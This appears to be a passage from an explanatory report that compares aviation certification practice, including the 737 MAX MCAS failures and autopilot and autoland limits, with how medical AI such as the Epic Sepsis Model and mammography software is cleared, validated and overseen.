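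The FAA has moved more slowly towards general rules and prefers to learn from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The agency will at first approve only learned systems. The distinction matters because evidence about a model applies only to the version that the engineers tested.

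### A standard that stops at level C

The joint committee has been writing a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. If both authorities accept it, manufacturers won't need to do the certification work twice. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the draft covers only models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stop learning before use. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment requires a level above C.

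The committee describes these limits as a guard against the risks of new technology. Arithmetic also suggests why level C is a convenient place to stop. The limit for a major failure condition is about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, so under the rule of three, engineers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to support it. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier calculation would fly those hours in about five weeks, but would need ten years to support the hazardous limit. Assurance levels are not failure rates, but when engineers cannot inspect a model's reasoning, they depend more on measured performance, which is much harder to measure above level C.

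EASA wants the draft in time to support its new rules, while the FAA thinks it concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects evidence about properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

Publication of the standard has slipped. The committee had about 1,800 comments to deal with after its first ballot, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Neither authority has an agreed method for levels A and B. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report published in June, also describes continuing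 uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The cruise-level adviser

One neural network has nonetheless passed part of the FAA's process. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is level D.

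Collins began with a paper describing the network, its conditions of use, its training data and its test results. It then went through the FAA's issue paper process, which settles how an applicant can comply when existing guidance doesn't fit. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project a "valuable pathfinder". The FAA did not relax its requirements just because the network was one component of a larger program.

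The case shows that the FAA can accept a learned component without new legislation, but it did not involve the hardest problems. At level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing down to the code, so two of the checks that do not work on neural networks did not apply. The task was also unusually easy to test because a conventional algorithm exists, so engineers could in principle calculate the right answer for any flight. A developer of mammography software has no such algorithm and must rely on radiologists' readings, biopsies and years of follow-up.

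### Medicine's standards for software

Medicine's version of development assurance is the international standard IEC 62304. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Class A software cannot cause injury, class B could cause minor injury, and class C could cause death or serious injury. This order is the reverse of aviation's, where A is the most severe level. Developers can lower the class by adding a safeguard outside the software. As in aviation, they assume the program will fail and consider what would happen, rather than trying to calculate how often it will fail.

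IEC 62304 requires planning, written requirements, testing, version control and a process for resolving problems, with more detailed design work in the higher safety classes. But it doesn't prescribe a particular measure of structural coverage, and it requires much less independent checking than DO-178C does at level A. It is therefore easier to apply to a neural network. A company can write a requirement that its software detect a certain proportion of cancers, test the software on a set of scans and record the result. That is a reasonable way to verify a learned model if the scans are representative, but the standard doesn't specify what would make them representative.

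A companion standard, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the resulting harm, reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In aviation the authority publishes the acceptable probabilities, whereas under ISO 14971 the manufacturer sets its own criteria, within the law, and may accept a remaining risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. This suits medicine, where every treatment carries some risk, but it also means that two companies can analyse similar products and reach different conclusions about what is safe enough.

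### Similarity to an earlier device

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a product to be substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The product must have the same intended use and be about as safe and effective. Any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA often asks for performance data, but it doesn't require a clinical trial for every device.

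Clearance can work well when the older device has a good record. But similarity to an older device is a weaker claim than safety, and that claim can weaken further with successive comparisons. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, warn that small added risks may accumulate over generations of devices. They also cite research finding that a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI. For 22.8% of orthopaedic AI devices, manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier product, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. They reported a test on past patients' data for another 68.6% and a formal trial for 8.6%.

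Aviation allows something similar. A manufacturer can add a new model to an old type certificate, and parts of the design that have not changed significantly may be able to meet older rules. However, the manufacturer must still show that the new model complies with whichever rules apply, and cannot rely on its resemblance to another aircraft alone.

The European Union relies on notified bodies, organisations that national governments authorise to assess devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls above the lowest risk class, so a notified body examines its technical documentation and audits the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, whereas in aviation, delegates may work for the company whose design they assess. Both arrangements create a conflict of interest, and in both the public authority has to supervise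 assessors it does not pay.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British industries such as nuclear power and rail have used them for decades. Standards in the English health service have also long required both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that installs it to produce one. The installer's safety case covers how a hospital sets up the product, and a regulator may never see that setup.

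The AI Clinician is a good test of the idea. This research system uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards, based on expert opinion and the medical literature, and turns them into scenarios in which a particular dose would be unsafe.

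Researchers tested the AI Clinician on records of past intensive care patients. In three of the four scenarios, it recommended fewer hazardous doses than doctors had given. In the fourth, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with rewards that penalised unsafe choices, which made it safer with no loss of measured performance.

This approach restores some of the traceability that is lost with neural networks. Nobody could trace a single weight to a requirement, but the team could trace each hazard to a rule about doses, then to the training rewards, and then to a test. However, the doctors may have had good reasons, not captured in the records, for some of the doses counted as hazardous. No patient received the software's recommendations, so the comparison can't show how patients would have fared. A safety case also covers only the hazards that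 the people who wrote it thought of.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning among the sources for the draft aviation standard. But the first issue of that standard doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it would exclude the AI Clinician.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,553 (about 96%) came through clearance, 40 were the first of their kind, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which usually requires clinical evidence. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the devices. Mesko reports that none used generative AI.

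The total is approximate. The FDA compiles its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and describes it as not comprehensive. The list also leaves out decision support that the law does not treat as a device.

Two recent studies looked for clinical evidence behind these products and found little. Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not state a study design, and six of the 368 that did described a randomised trial. Only three reported patient outcomes, and 31 gave the demographics of the people studied. The median sample size, where stated, was 300.

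In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined devices authorised up to December 2025 and linked 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. Twenty-eight of those trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect result, and three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

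Both studies cover only public evidence, which is incomplete. The FDA notes that its public summaries leave out most of the information that companies may submit. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's documents, so they could easily have missed trials that began after clearance or that other researchers ran. The title's "3 actually tested" is therefore too strong. Still, a hospital choosing a product can usually see only the public evidence, and for most products that evidence doesn't show whether patients do better.

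Some devices don't need an outcome trial. If software measures the volume of an organ, for example, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. The case for a trial is stronger when a device changes who receives treatment or how closely a doctor looks, because its benefit then depends on what people do with the output.

### Why medicine went first

A missed cancer or an undetected case of sepsis can kill a patient. The FAA classes a failure that could kill one passenger as hazardous, which points to level B. The draft standard for learned software goes no higher than level C, and EASA's guidance initially excludes levels A and B. On a straightforward reading of the severity grades, hospitals already use learned models in roles for which aviation has no agreed method of approval.

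This reading can be challenged because the grade depends on what the clinician does. Collins's adviser could be level D because a pilot considers each recommendation. Image-reading software might likewise merit a lower grade if a radiologist reads every scan before seeing its marks. The argument is weaker if the software determines how much human attention a scan receives, as it did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

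Medicine also had more to gain from learned software. Conventional autopilots already fly well, so an authority that refuses a learned one gives up little. Nobody has hand-written a program that reads mammograms as well as a radiologist, so refusing learned software could leave more cancers undetected. The aerospace manufacturers' association AIA argues that AI should meet the same safety requirements as conventional software that does the same job. In medicine there is often no conventional software to compare AI with, so the comparison is with clinicians, who also make mistakes.

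The better defence of medicine's early start is that trials can measure the mistakes medical software makes, whereas the failures feared in aviation are too rare for trials to measure. Trials could make up for the lack of a mature method of learning assurance, but the public record suggests that manufacturers seldom run them.

Regulators could still adopt several practices from aviation now. They could require a fixed version of each model, set data requirements based on the patients it will serve, and require stricter independent checks where the possible harm is greater. But aviation has no finished method for them to copy for the most dangerous uses.

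## Operating limits and disengagement

An authority approves a system only for the conditions in which the applicant has shown that it works, and these are its operating limits. For an autopilot, the approval also covers how the system disengages, because the pilots may have to take over within seconds. Medical software has written limits too, but they are much harder to check when a patient is waiting.

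### The autopilot rule

The US rule on flight guidance systems in large aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1329 (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*). The FAA issued the current version in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) to address vulnerabilities in these systems. Manufacturers can follow the advice in the FAA's AC 25.1329-1C to comply.

Each pilot should be able to engage the autopilot with one switch. The cockpit must then show that the autopilot is engaged by something other than the switch's position, since the switch can be on when the autopilot is not. The display must also show the active mode (what the autopilot is doing now) and any armed mode (what it will do next). Crews have missed mode changes on these displays, especially when busy, so the FAA advises adding an alert where a missed change could be dangerous.

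A pilot disconnects the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel. Each pilot must have one and should be able to find it by touch without shifting their grip. Pushing hard on the controls should normally disconnect the autopilot too. On some aircraft 25 pounds of force is enough, but a pilot who bumps the column while getting into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot. The manufacturer must assess what would happen if the button failed, and the FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the backup.

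The rule limits how abruptly the aircraft may move when the autopilot engages, changes mode or disconnects. In normal conditions it allows only a "minor transient", a disturbance that pilots can handle easily and that does not significantly reduce safety margins. In rare conditions or after a failure, disconnection may cause a "significant transient", which might injure someone but must not demand exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning distinct from every other cockpit warning. The sound should continue until someone silences it or re-engages the autopilot.

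A warning at disconnection sometimes comes too late. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can hold the aircraft level by steering steadily against the roll, and the crew may not notice. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and disconnects, the aircraft rolls. The FAA says such situations have led to loss of control and recommends an earlier alert, under the heading "bark before bite".

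### Automatic landing

In thick fog, an airliner can land itself by following radio beams from an instrument landing system (ILS), a set of transmitters beside the runway. The FAA revised its approval criteria in May 2026, in *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. The manufacturer must show that the chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway is no more than one in a million. The same limit applies to touching down more than 2,700 feet past the start, and to landing with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline, which is five feet from the edge of a 150-foot-wide runway.

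Engineers estimate these probabilities with flight tests and simulations that vary the aircraft's weight, the wind, the turbulence and the slope of the runway. The results hold only for the range of conditions they included, so an approved landing depends on several things at once:

- **Wind.** The flight manual should state the headwind, tailwind and crosswind on which the analysis relied.
- **Visibility.** Instruments beside the runway measure how far a pilot could see along it. In the FAA's *N 8900.443* (2017), the minimum at the touchdown end ranged from 300 to 700 feet, depending on the aircraft's equipment.
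- **Equipment.** The manual names the type of ILS that the manufacturer used for certification. One of the FAA's sample pages also requires two hydraulic systems, two sources of electrical power and a windscreen wiper for each pilot.
- **Airline and crew.** Approval of the equipment does not authorise an airline to use it in fog. The airline needs separate permission, under the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018). Pilots must know how to respond to equipment failures and to visibility that drops below the minimum during the approach, according to the regulation reprinted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*.

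If the wind or visibility is outside the limits before the approach, the crew can wait, go to another airport or, if they can see well enough, land by hand. During the approach, the response to a problem depends on the equipment and the aircraft's height. The most capable systems are "fail-operational", meaning they can finish the landing after any single component fails. Their approval includes an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, but if it fails below, the system can continue.

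Some aircraft display LAND 3 when the automatic landing system is fail-operational and LAND 2 when it has less redundancy. A LAND 2 system is "fail-passive", meaning a fault won't push the aircraft off its path, but the pilots may have to take over or climb away. They can do this very close to the ground. In the FAA's sample manual, an aircraft that begins an automatic climb at 50 feet sinks another 20 feet before climbing.

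Ong and colleagues use automatic landing as their example of a firm boundary, writing that pilots may not use it outside its certified conditions, such as crosswind limits. The rules on wind are a little looser. The FAA does not impose a wind limit on the landing system unless the system's behaviour requires one. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.113 General* (2022) allows higher wind limits when the crew will decide at 200 feet or above whether to land, provided that they can rely on the view outside as an independent check for poor performance. The limits without that view must still be at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind.

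Limits also depend on people looking them up. In one landing accident, the crosswind limit for the wet runway and visibility was 10 knots. The first officer took out the manual to check the limit, but the captain was confident that it was 20 knots and signalled to put the manual away.

### What limits mean for medical software

A medical device's intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for. It usually covers who should use the device and on which patients, and the instructions may add requirements for equipment and setting. For a hypothetical sepsis alert, the limits might look like this:

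| Limit | Example | How a hospital could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Prompts staff to assess a patient, but does not rule out sepsis | Training and audits, since the software can't tell how a doctor interprets a low score |
| Patient population | Adults admitted to general wards | Automatically for age and ward, if the record is correct |
| Input equipment | Blood results from specified tests, in specified units | Automatically, before calculating each score |
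| Site | Hospitals similar to those that supplied the training data | By testing the alert on the hospital's own patients |

In its paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants what the boundaries of an AI system's intended operation are, and "What should the system not be used for?" These would also be good questions for a hospital to ask a supplier.

Some of the autopilot rule transfers easily to medical alerts. If a patient is 15 and the alert is for adults, the software can withhold the score. It should then display "not scored" and the reason, because staff could mistake a blank space for a low risk. An "on" setting shouldn't count as evidence that the alert is working for a particular patient, just as a switch position doesn't count in a cockpit.

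Medical AI has a problem similar to the iced wing. Many prediction models fill in a missing blood test with a typical value, so the score still looks normal even when several tests are missing and the score is mostly a guess. A developer could limit how many values the software may fill in and have it warn staff as a patient's record approaches that limit.

### Why an unfamiliar patient is harder to detect than a crosswind

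Crosswind is a single number that instruments can measure regardless of how the autopilot works. Test pilots can fly in progressively stronger crosswinds to find where performance becomes unacceptable. No such scale exists for how much a patient differs from those in a medical AI's training data. Each of a patient's measurements may fall within the usual range even when the combination is rare, as with a young woman who is both pregnant and on dialysis.

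Checking for new combinations doesn't solve this. A model that used only 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient would have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million, and the records of 100,000 patients could include fewer than a tenth of them. Real models use more facts, many of them numerical, so almost every patient is new in some respect. Most of these differences don't matter, and models are trained so that they will work on people they have not seen.

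Researchers have developed out-of-distribution detectors, programs that estimate how far an input is from the training data. They can be good at catching gross errors, such as a photograph of a foot sent to software that reads chest X-rays. Subtler cases are harder because the important difference may be something the software never receives, such as the use of a new drug that lowers fever. The detector then classes the patient's data as ordinary, and the model's own confidence may be high.

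Detectors also raise false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 patients are unsuitable for the sepsis alert, a detector that catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would withhold 80 unreliable scores and 495 reliable ones. It would also let 20 unreliable scores through. This might be worthwhile if staff assess the rejected patients carefully, though it would add to their work. A hospital couldn't calculate these figures without first deciding which patients count as unsuitable.

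### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of software that did worse at a new site. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

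Wong and colleagues used the area under the curve to measure how well the score ranked patients. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They found a value of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it produced alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

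Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. The objection may be fair, but it makes local tuning a condition of safe use, like the right ILS on a runway. A hospital that used the model without tuning it would have been operating outside the model's limits, and nothing would have warned the staff.

A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggested a problem that tuning might not fix. The model's area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, performance fell to about the level of chance. The model seemed to be picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests they had ordered, so its alerts would be least useful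 for patients whom doctors had overlooked.

Both studies tested the original version. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm* (Ross, 2022), in the news site STAT, reports that Epic has since changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but they also mean that two hospitals with the "same" product may be running different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the other.

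### Testing software locally

Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients before staff act on its output. The hospital usually runs the model without showing anyone its scores, and later compares them with what happened to the patients. It then chooses a threshold or decides not to use the model. British researchers worked this way when they had to recalibrate Google's mammography software at 12 sites.

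The main difficulty is finding enough cases. If a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of about 80%, a hospital needs about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 246 patients with sepsis to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If sepsis occurs in 5% of admissions, this requires about 4,900 admissions. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would reach that number in six months, while one with 2,000 would need nearly two and a half years. If a nurse took 15 minutes to review each record, the review would take over 1,200 hours. Automatic criteria take far less staff time but misclassify some patients. A separate estimate for a smaller group, such as people on dialysis, needs 246 sepsis cases from that group.

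Many hospitals don't test their models locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Small hospitals have the fewest cases and usually the fewest analysts, so they would benefit most from pooling their data or sharing a testing service.

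Airlines avoid most of this expense because every aircraft of a type matches the approved design. Automatic landing is a partial exception, because its manual covers the runway's elevation and slope and the ground under the approach, whose shape can distort height readings. Surveyors can measure a runway in advance, and it stays the same from week to week. But a hospital's patients change, so even a careful local test becomes less reliable with time.

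### Assistants that accept any question

Operating limits are hardest to set for language-model assistants, because doctors can ask them almost anything and will usually get a fluent answer. Ong and colleagues contrast generative AI with earlier aviation automation, which had explicit failure modes and standard alerts. They consider it an open question whether engineers can give it comparable boundaries.

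Developers can probably hold a medical AI to operating limits, at least in part. They can train the model to decline certain questions or ask for missing information, or they can put the limit outside the model. For example, a drug-information assistant might answer only from the hospital's approved list of medicines, with a separate program blocking everything else. This resembles the independent monitor on an autopilot and has the same weakness. If the blocking program is a similar language model, both may misunderstand the same question.

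Tests from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should not have answered outright, because the answer was unknown, the premise was false or essential details were missing. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at recognising when not to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, even though it usually improves their answers to questions that can be answered. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

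In medicine, the models did better when the danger was obvious. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) graded models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 doctors. The models scored relatively well on referring emergencies and worse on seeking missing context. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a consumer product on scenarios written by clinicians. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but in more than half of all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

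Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and the newer ones may well do better. Even with a higher score, though, a hospital couldn't check before relying on the system that the day's conditions are acceptable, as a pilot can with a crosswind limit. For now, hospitals can get closer to that by buying assistants for narrow tasks, with limits that ordinary software can enforce. A general assistant's limits depend largely on the doctor's ability to spot a bad answer, and doctors often consult it because they don't know the answer themselves.

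## What approval assumes pilots and clinicians will do

Approval can depend on people as well as equipment. When engineers grade how severe a failure would be, they may assume the pilots will notice and correct it, which can make the failure look much less severe. Most clinical decision support similarly relies on a doctor or nurse to notice when the advice is wrong.

In the earlier fault-tree example, this person would take the place of the monitor. Engineers can count on a monitor only if they know roughly how often it fails and the original fault doesn't disable it too. Boeing and the FAA overlooked both conditions when they certified the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

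### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a new version of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. To counter this upward push, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

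MCAS was not part of the autopilot. It worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, sets out its logic in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
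2. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels.
4. If they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took its data from only one (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). One faulty sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

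Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend the software to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, later reviewed the certification. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chairman describes a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

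### A failure rated as major

Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Under the fail-safe principle, a catastrophic rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, promptly re-trim the aircraft and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to manage. In the accidents, the first movements lasted nine or ten seconds and moved the stabiliser about two and a half degrees, and further movements followed.

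The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dated back at least to FAA advice from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

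Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. The pilots in the simulator felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. A real sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses. The sensor fault was a common cause, since it both triggered MCAS and made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

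Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic", according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's summary of an investigation by its Democratic staff. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* recounts that Boeing employees did not tell the FAA and that the company did not re-run its safety assessments on the expanded software. In the NTSB's somewhat different account, pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the 2016 change, and Boeing kept the same ratings. Either way, Boeing did not add the second sensor.

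For less usual flight conditions, Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, which set a limit of one failure in 10 million flight hours. Boeing met that limit partly by assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which allowed MCAS itself to fail about once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not standard practice. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights.

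### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The plane landed safely.

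A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered it until the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, in which it described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The flight data suggest that the crew did use the switches, but the stabiliser had already moved too far, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The switches also disable the pilots' electric trim, leaving a wheel that they must turn by hand, which can take a lot of force at high speed. The crew apparently turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board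 died.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the resistance of the hand-operated wheel. Boeing had assumed that any trained crew could handle the failure, but only one of the three crews succeeded, and that crew had a third pilot to help.

### What the FAA didn't know

The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. It kept the MCAS safety documents at first, then delegated those too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

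Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the information was scattered among several documents and teams. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training didn't fully know what the software did. The panel thought more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but it did not consider extensive delegation unsafe if the authority supervises it properly.

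### Recommendations and the 2020 law

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to reconsider their assumptions about pilots, taking into account every alert a fault could produce. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that help a crew decide what to do first when several alerts appear together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further the next month, recommending that designers remove hazards where they can rather than rely on pilots to deal with them.

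Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. As Elias explains, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical design details or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has reviewed and validated the assessment's assumptions about how people will behave.

The law also requires manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times, based on test data or other technical validation and on accepted human-factors science. This provision, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, applies only once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. Meanwhile, industry has produced its own methods. *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, lists a 2024 method for predicting crew errors and a 2025 guide to choosing representative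 pilots for tests.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The revised software compares both sensors and normally activates only once for each high-angle event. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. The redesign was probably the more important change, because it made the aircraft less dependent on pilots responding quickly and correctly.

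### When nothing has broken

People can also fail as a safeguard when the equipment works as designed. In July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, were approaching San Francisco by eye because part of the runway's landing system was out of service. According to the NTSB's 2014 accident report, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made it start to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the automatic thrust control into HOLD mode, which no longer maintained the aircraft's speed.

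The display showed HOLD, but the pilot still expected the system to maintain speed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and hit the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also cited the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

A hospital can have a similar problem when staff rely on a sepsis alert that isn't scoring their patient. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gives no warning. Asiana's crew made an error of omission. Most experiments on medical AI have studied commission, which is easier to set up, so they provide less evidence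 about patients whom staff overlook because no alert fired.

### The FDA's independent-review test

US law assumes that clinicians can act as a safeguard. Decision support software is exempt from device review only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it meets the other conditions described earlier.

The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The agency looks for a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, how it works and the evidence behind it. The software should also show relevant information about the patient and identify anything missing. For example, a program that recommends a drug might show the guideline it used, the patient's kidney function and the date of the test. The urgency of the decision also matters, because a clinician who must act at once may not have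 time to review this information.

The test concerns what clinicians are able to review, and doesn't require the developer to measure how often they spot a wrong recommendation. Boeing's assumption about pilots had the same gap. The two crews had working cutout switches and a written procedure, but both still lost control. The gap matters most for software that passes the test, because the FDA may never examine how people use it.

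As early as March 2019, the Petrie-Flom Center's *A Healthcare Frame for the Boeing Crashes* suggested that AI could put doctors in a position like that of the 737 pilots. The article noted that doctors already struggled with too many alerts from simpler decision support. It also compared the FAA's delegation with a since-ended FDA pilot programme that vetted software companies instead of examining each product.

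### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Researchers can test this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

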